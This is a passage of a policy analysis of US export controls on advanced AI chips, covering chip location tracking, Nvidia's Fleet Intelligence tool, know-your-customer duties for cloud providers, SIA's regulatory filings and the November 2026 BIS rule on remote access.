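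SIA raises the loss of foreign trust in all three documents, but has less evidence for it than for its other objections. Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025, and Transformer suggests that the bill added to their concern. But the relevant buyers are outside China, in places such as Malaysia, India and the Gulf, and SIA has not estimated how many of them would switch. As with country caps, buyers can switch only if a rival has enough good chips to sell.

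Tracking could even win customers if it made licences easier to get. The drafters hoped it would allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. In case SIA was right, the July draft would have the department compare American chips with competing foreign chips every year. If tracking put American companies at a disadvantage, the department could extend US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips, and waive the tracking rules if that didn't work.

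### What Nvidia's own tool shows

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, worked as a particle physicist and designed chips before entering Congress. In 2025 he told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, Newsroom America reports. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence on its own.

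Nvidia's actions later that month support him. On 30 November, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent out access to them. Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It assesses location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

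Nvidia, SIA's largest accelerator maker, is tracking chips with a method much like the one in the bill, at a scale well beyond a laboratory demonstration. It is therefore hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in any basic sense. Nvidia evidently also believes it can impose tracking on foreign customers without losing them.

One reseller's reaction supports this. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports the views of Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved. He worried more that the latest US export rules would delay honest buyers and vilify a whole region. He is only one reseller, and he sells Nvidia's products, but his priorities are what one would expect while the chips are scarce.

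Fleet Intelligence does not answer the harder half of SIA's objection, because Nvidia has shown it working mainly for customers who chose to install it. Those customers want to monitor the health of their machines and have no reason to falsify the results. Tracking required by law would also have to work on owners who could make millions by defeating it. The software is free and open-source, as Martin notes, which lets outsiders check it for backdoors but also lets a dishonest owner study and alter it. The cryptographic identity check limits what such an owner can fake, but it can't force the owner to keep the software running.

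Nvidia's requirement is also narrower than the bill. It could miss a distributor that imports chips only to ship them to China, because such a distributor is not a neocloud and might never switch the chips on in Malaysia. Nvidia can decide which customers must comply and what happens to those who don't, and it can drop the policy when the political pressure eases. The Chip Security Act would impose the duty on every exporter of covered chips, including Nvidia's competitors, and would require exporters to report suspected diversion to the government. A company that already tracks its customers might prefer such a law, since its rivals would have to do the same.

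### Foster's plan for a licence to operate

According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a licence check before a chip could connect. This revives part of his original plan. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Chip Security Act took up only the tracking.

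This kind of licence check would make a smuggled chip useless to its new owner, which pings can't do. It would also reach beyond export control, because the government could require a licence to operate chips that never leave the United States and attach conditions on how their owners use them.

The objections to a licence check would also be stronger than those to a location check, because a fault could shut down a data centre rather than just raise a false alarm. Whoever controlled the licences could also shut one down deliberately, which would give foreign governments good reason to worry. Nvidia's argument against kill switches has little force against location checks, but it would apply almost directly to this bill.

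## Checking who rents computing power: whose duty is it?

A location check can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips never move. To detect this, somebody has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

For a long time, US export rules did not require cloud providers to check who rented their computing power. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that no exporter could have sold it.

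### The proposal to identify cloud customers

Banks must check who their clients are and report suspicious ones. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies whose customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The companies would verify these customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The duty would not cover customers below a set threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed.

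Egan and Heim saw an advantage in regulating the rental of computing power as well as the sale of chips. An exporter has little control over a chip once it has shipped, but a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time.

Very large training runs are also hard to overlook. The Biden administration used 10^26 operations as its mark for a training run that the government should know about. If H100s run at 40% of their top speed, that takes:

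10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the bill would be about $140 million. Few customers spend that much, and a cloud company would normally know who they were. A customer who splits the work among several shell companies or providers is harder to catch. Somebody would have to check who owns the companies and compare the records of different providers.

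In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule with two parts. The first, based on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. The second, based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, would have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Neither part covered American customers, so the government would have learned little from the rule about most frontier developers.

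Trade groups for cloud and internet companies objected that foreign customers would move to providers that asked fewer questions, and that criminals would give false identities. The first objection resembles SIA's argument about design-out. The second is stronger against the identity checks on small accounts than against the reports on training runs, because a customer with a nine-figure bill would find it harder to keep up a false name.

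The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports. Trump left in place the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend export-control law so that BIS could require a licence for remote access to chips as well as for their export. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

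### SIA's few words on renting

BIS also raised cloud access when it asked the industry for comments on its October 2023 rule. In January 2024, SIA answered five of the rule's seven numbered questions, on subjects such as on-chip mechanisms, foreign employees and the meaning of "headquartered". It skipped the first and the last without giving a reason, and none of its answers covers renting computing power. Most of SIA's members don't sell cloud services, so they may have left the subject to companies that do.

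In one sentence near the end of its April 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, SIA noted that chips had become the main target of controls on AI, and that ways to use AI computing power without having the chips "fall outside semiconductor companies' ability to control". It did not say what the government should do about them.

The sentence is too short to show whether SIA was only describing a gap or trying to shift the burden to cloud companies. BIS still held at the time that renting out computing power was not an export, so there was a gap to describe. The sentence also comes at the end of a long complaint about a chip rule, which fits an attempt to shift the burden. But cloud companies are the biggest buyers of accelerators, and a rule that drove away their customers would reduce orders for some SIA members. That may be why SIA pointed to the gap without proposing a way to close it.

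SIA's claim about control is also too strong for Nvidia, the member that matters most here. Nvidia already requires neoclouds to use its tracking tool, and now it wants lists of their customers too. While its chips are scarce, it can make handing over these lists a condition of getting them. A company that supplies power chips for the same servers has no such leverage, so SIA's claim may still be true of most of its members.

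A customer list is only as reliable as the neocloud's own checks, and a customer on the list may be renting on behalf of someone else. The list also gives Nvidia commercially valuable information about who is buying computing power from whom, so a neocloud might reasonably prefer to give the names to a government agency.

### How much a chip seller can find out

SIA has said much more about the checks that its own members must make before a sale. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear in May that this applies even if the buyer is somewhere else, so exporters need a licence to sell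 these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule depends on what "headquartered" means. In January 2024, SIA asked BIS to go by the country under whose laws a company is organised. An exporter can usually look this up, but the parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. SIA's test, read literally, would let their subsidiaries in Singapore buy controlled chips without a licence, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. SIA's practical questions were better. It asked whether an exporter could rely on a customer's website or would need a signed certificate, how often the exporter had to check again, and what would count as control if BIS preferred a test based on control.

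When BIS asked how to help chip factories recognise orders that need a licence, SIA also replied that a published list of companies would be more useful than another "red flag", or warning sign, because exporters could load the list into the software they already use to screen customers. A list is easy to apply and treats every exporter alike, but smugglers can set up a new company faster than BIS can list it.

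BIS tried to deal with this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. If one listed company holds 30% of a distributor and another holds 25%, the distributor is covered even though it isn't listed itself.

SIA objected that the rule would add thousands of companies, and possibly tens of thousands, to the more than 16,000 parties already on the three lists the rule drew on. Many of the added companies would be in harmless businesses, and foreign competitors could sell to them freely. SIA also wrote that judging the risk of diversion was "an important government function" and that the rule shifted it to industry.

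Some of its evidence for this is persuasive. Exporters buy ownership data from screening companies that use different sources, so two exporters can reach opposite conclusions about the same customer. The tools available then were also unlikely to add up the stakes of several listed owners. Investigating whether a customer has military ties could put employees in danger, because some countries may treat such research as espionage. SIA wanted BIS to help the screening companies align their lists and to give exporters at least 60 more days.

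SIA also wanted BIS to apply the ownership rule only to listed companies that had diverted goods through affiliates or were at significant risk of doing so. That would spare many ordinary businesses, but BIS would often have to discover a scheme before the rule could help prevent it. SIA could reply that exporters already may not sell to a company they know is a front, whoever owns it. An ownership rule also does little against a shell company whose registered owner has no visible ties to anyone.

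BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). SIA had requested a delay less than two weeks before the suspension began, but the suspension was part of a trade truce between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, in which China also suspended export controls of its own. The suspension therefore provides little evidence about SIA's influence.

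SIA's filings differ on how much exporters know about their customers. In January 2024 it asked what BIS expected of an exporter that might not know how its chips would finally be used, because it sells to a server builder, which sells to distributors, which sell to their own customers. In April 2025, when it wanted BIS to allow licence-free sales through distributors, SIA wrote that a manufacturer supplying a data centre has to understand the intended use, networking and energy consumption to deliver the right products. SIA said this "typically means" that the manufacturer knows the end user beforehand, even when it sells through distributors.

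Both statements can be true. A company that sells loose chips may be three sales away from the data centre, while a company that designs a whole system must talk to the people who will run it. Each statement also suited the request SIA was making at the time. The second is a useful admission because it implies that, for large AI systems, somebody in the supply chain usually already knows the buyer. A customer check would then mostly mean verifying and passing on information the sale requires anyway. It would not reveal the buyer's own customers, who may sign up months after the servers arrive.

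### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to customers who rent computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the seller has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

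The line is 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, and Wiley gives the same figure. For H100s, this comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A set of 760 H100s is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. As algorithms improve, the same chips will need less time to train an equally capable model, so BIS would have to keep lowering this threshold too.

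The rule applies the licence requirement to the chip and its use, so BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without abandoning it. If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis by letting it regulate the service directly.

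BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check their customers, including who owns them indirectly. SIA's complaints about inconsistent ownership data apply here too. But an exporter can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts.

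The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. SIA had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it would concentrate the market among a few large cloud companies, and this exemption could have a similar effect.

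BIS again issued an interim final rule, the procedure SIA dislikes. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The industry advises on export rules through technical committees that belong to BIS, so those committees may have given SIA little access to the people who wrote this rule. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and SIA has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

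### Where the new checks could fail

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in total, and every provider would stay below the threshold. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model, but the developer could easily run copies of a finished model at each site. Only an agency that collected records from all ten providers would see the total.

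To rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, a data centre would have to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos to TikTok's users and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both. Providers can learn something from how heavily the chips and the network are used, but a customer that wants to hide a training run could try to disguise the pattern.

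The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. A chip an American manufacturer sells to a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese company that rents it there would not trigger the licence requirement. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would at least have required the customer to be identified.

Some checks depend on companies that the US government can hardly supervise. A January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company would have to turn away Chinese military customers on behalf of the US government. It would have little reason to do this well, and American inspectors would have trouble checking.

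### What oversight of frontier training would need

Export control often requires knowing only who the customer is and where its parent company is based. Oversight of frontier AI has to cover developers that export rules don't target, including American ones. Several of these developers own data centres, so they can use chips without going through a cloud company and would have to report to the government themselves.

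BIS proposed this in September 2024, in a separate rule that would have required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. That rule also rested on Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked before BIS had finalised the rule. Going by what Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote about the training of the Claude models released in 2026, the old trigger would miss most of them, so a new version would need a different one.

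A report that a training run has taken place also doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. To judge that, the government would need safety test results and a way to check them, and it would need the power to act if the results were bad. Cloud companies can help check whether a developer has left a large run out of its reports by comparing the computing power it declared with what it rented. Chipmakers can do something similar for developers that own their data centres, since chipmakers know roughly how many chips each developer has bought.
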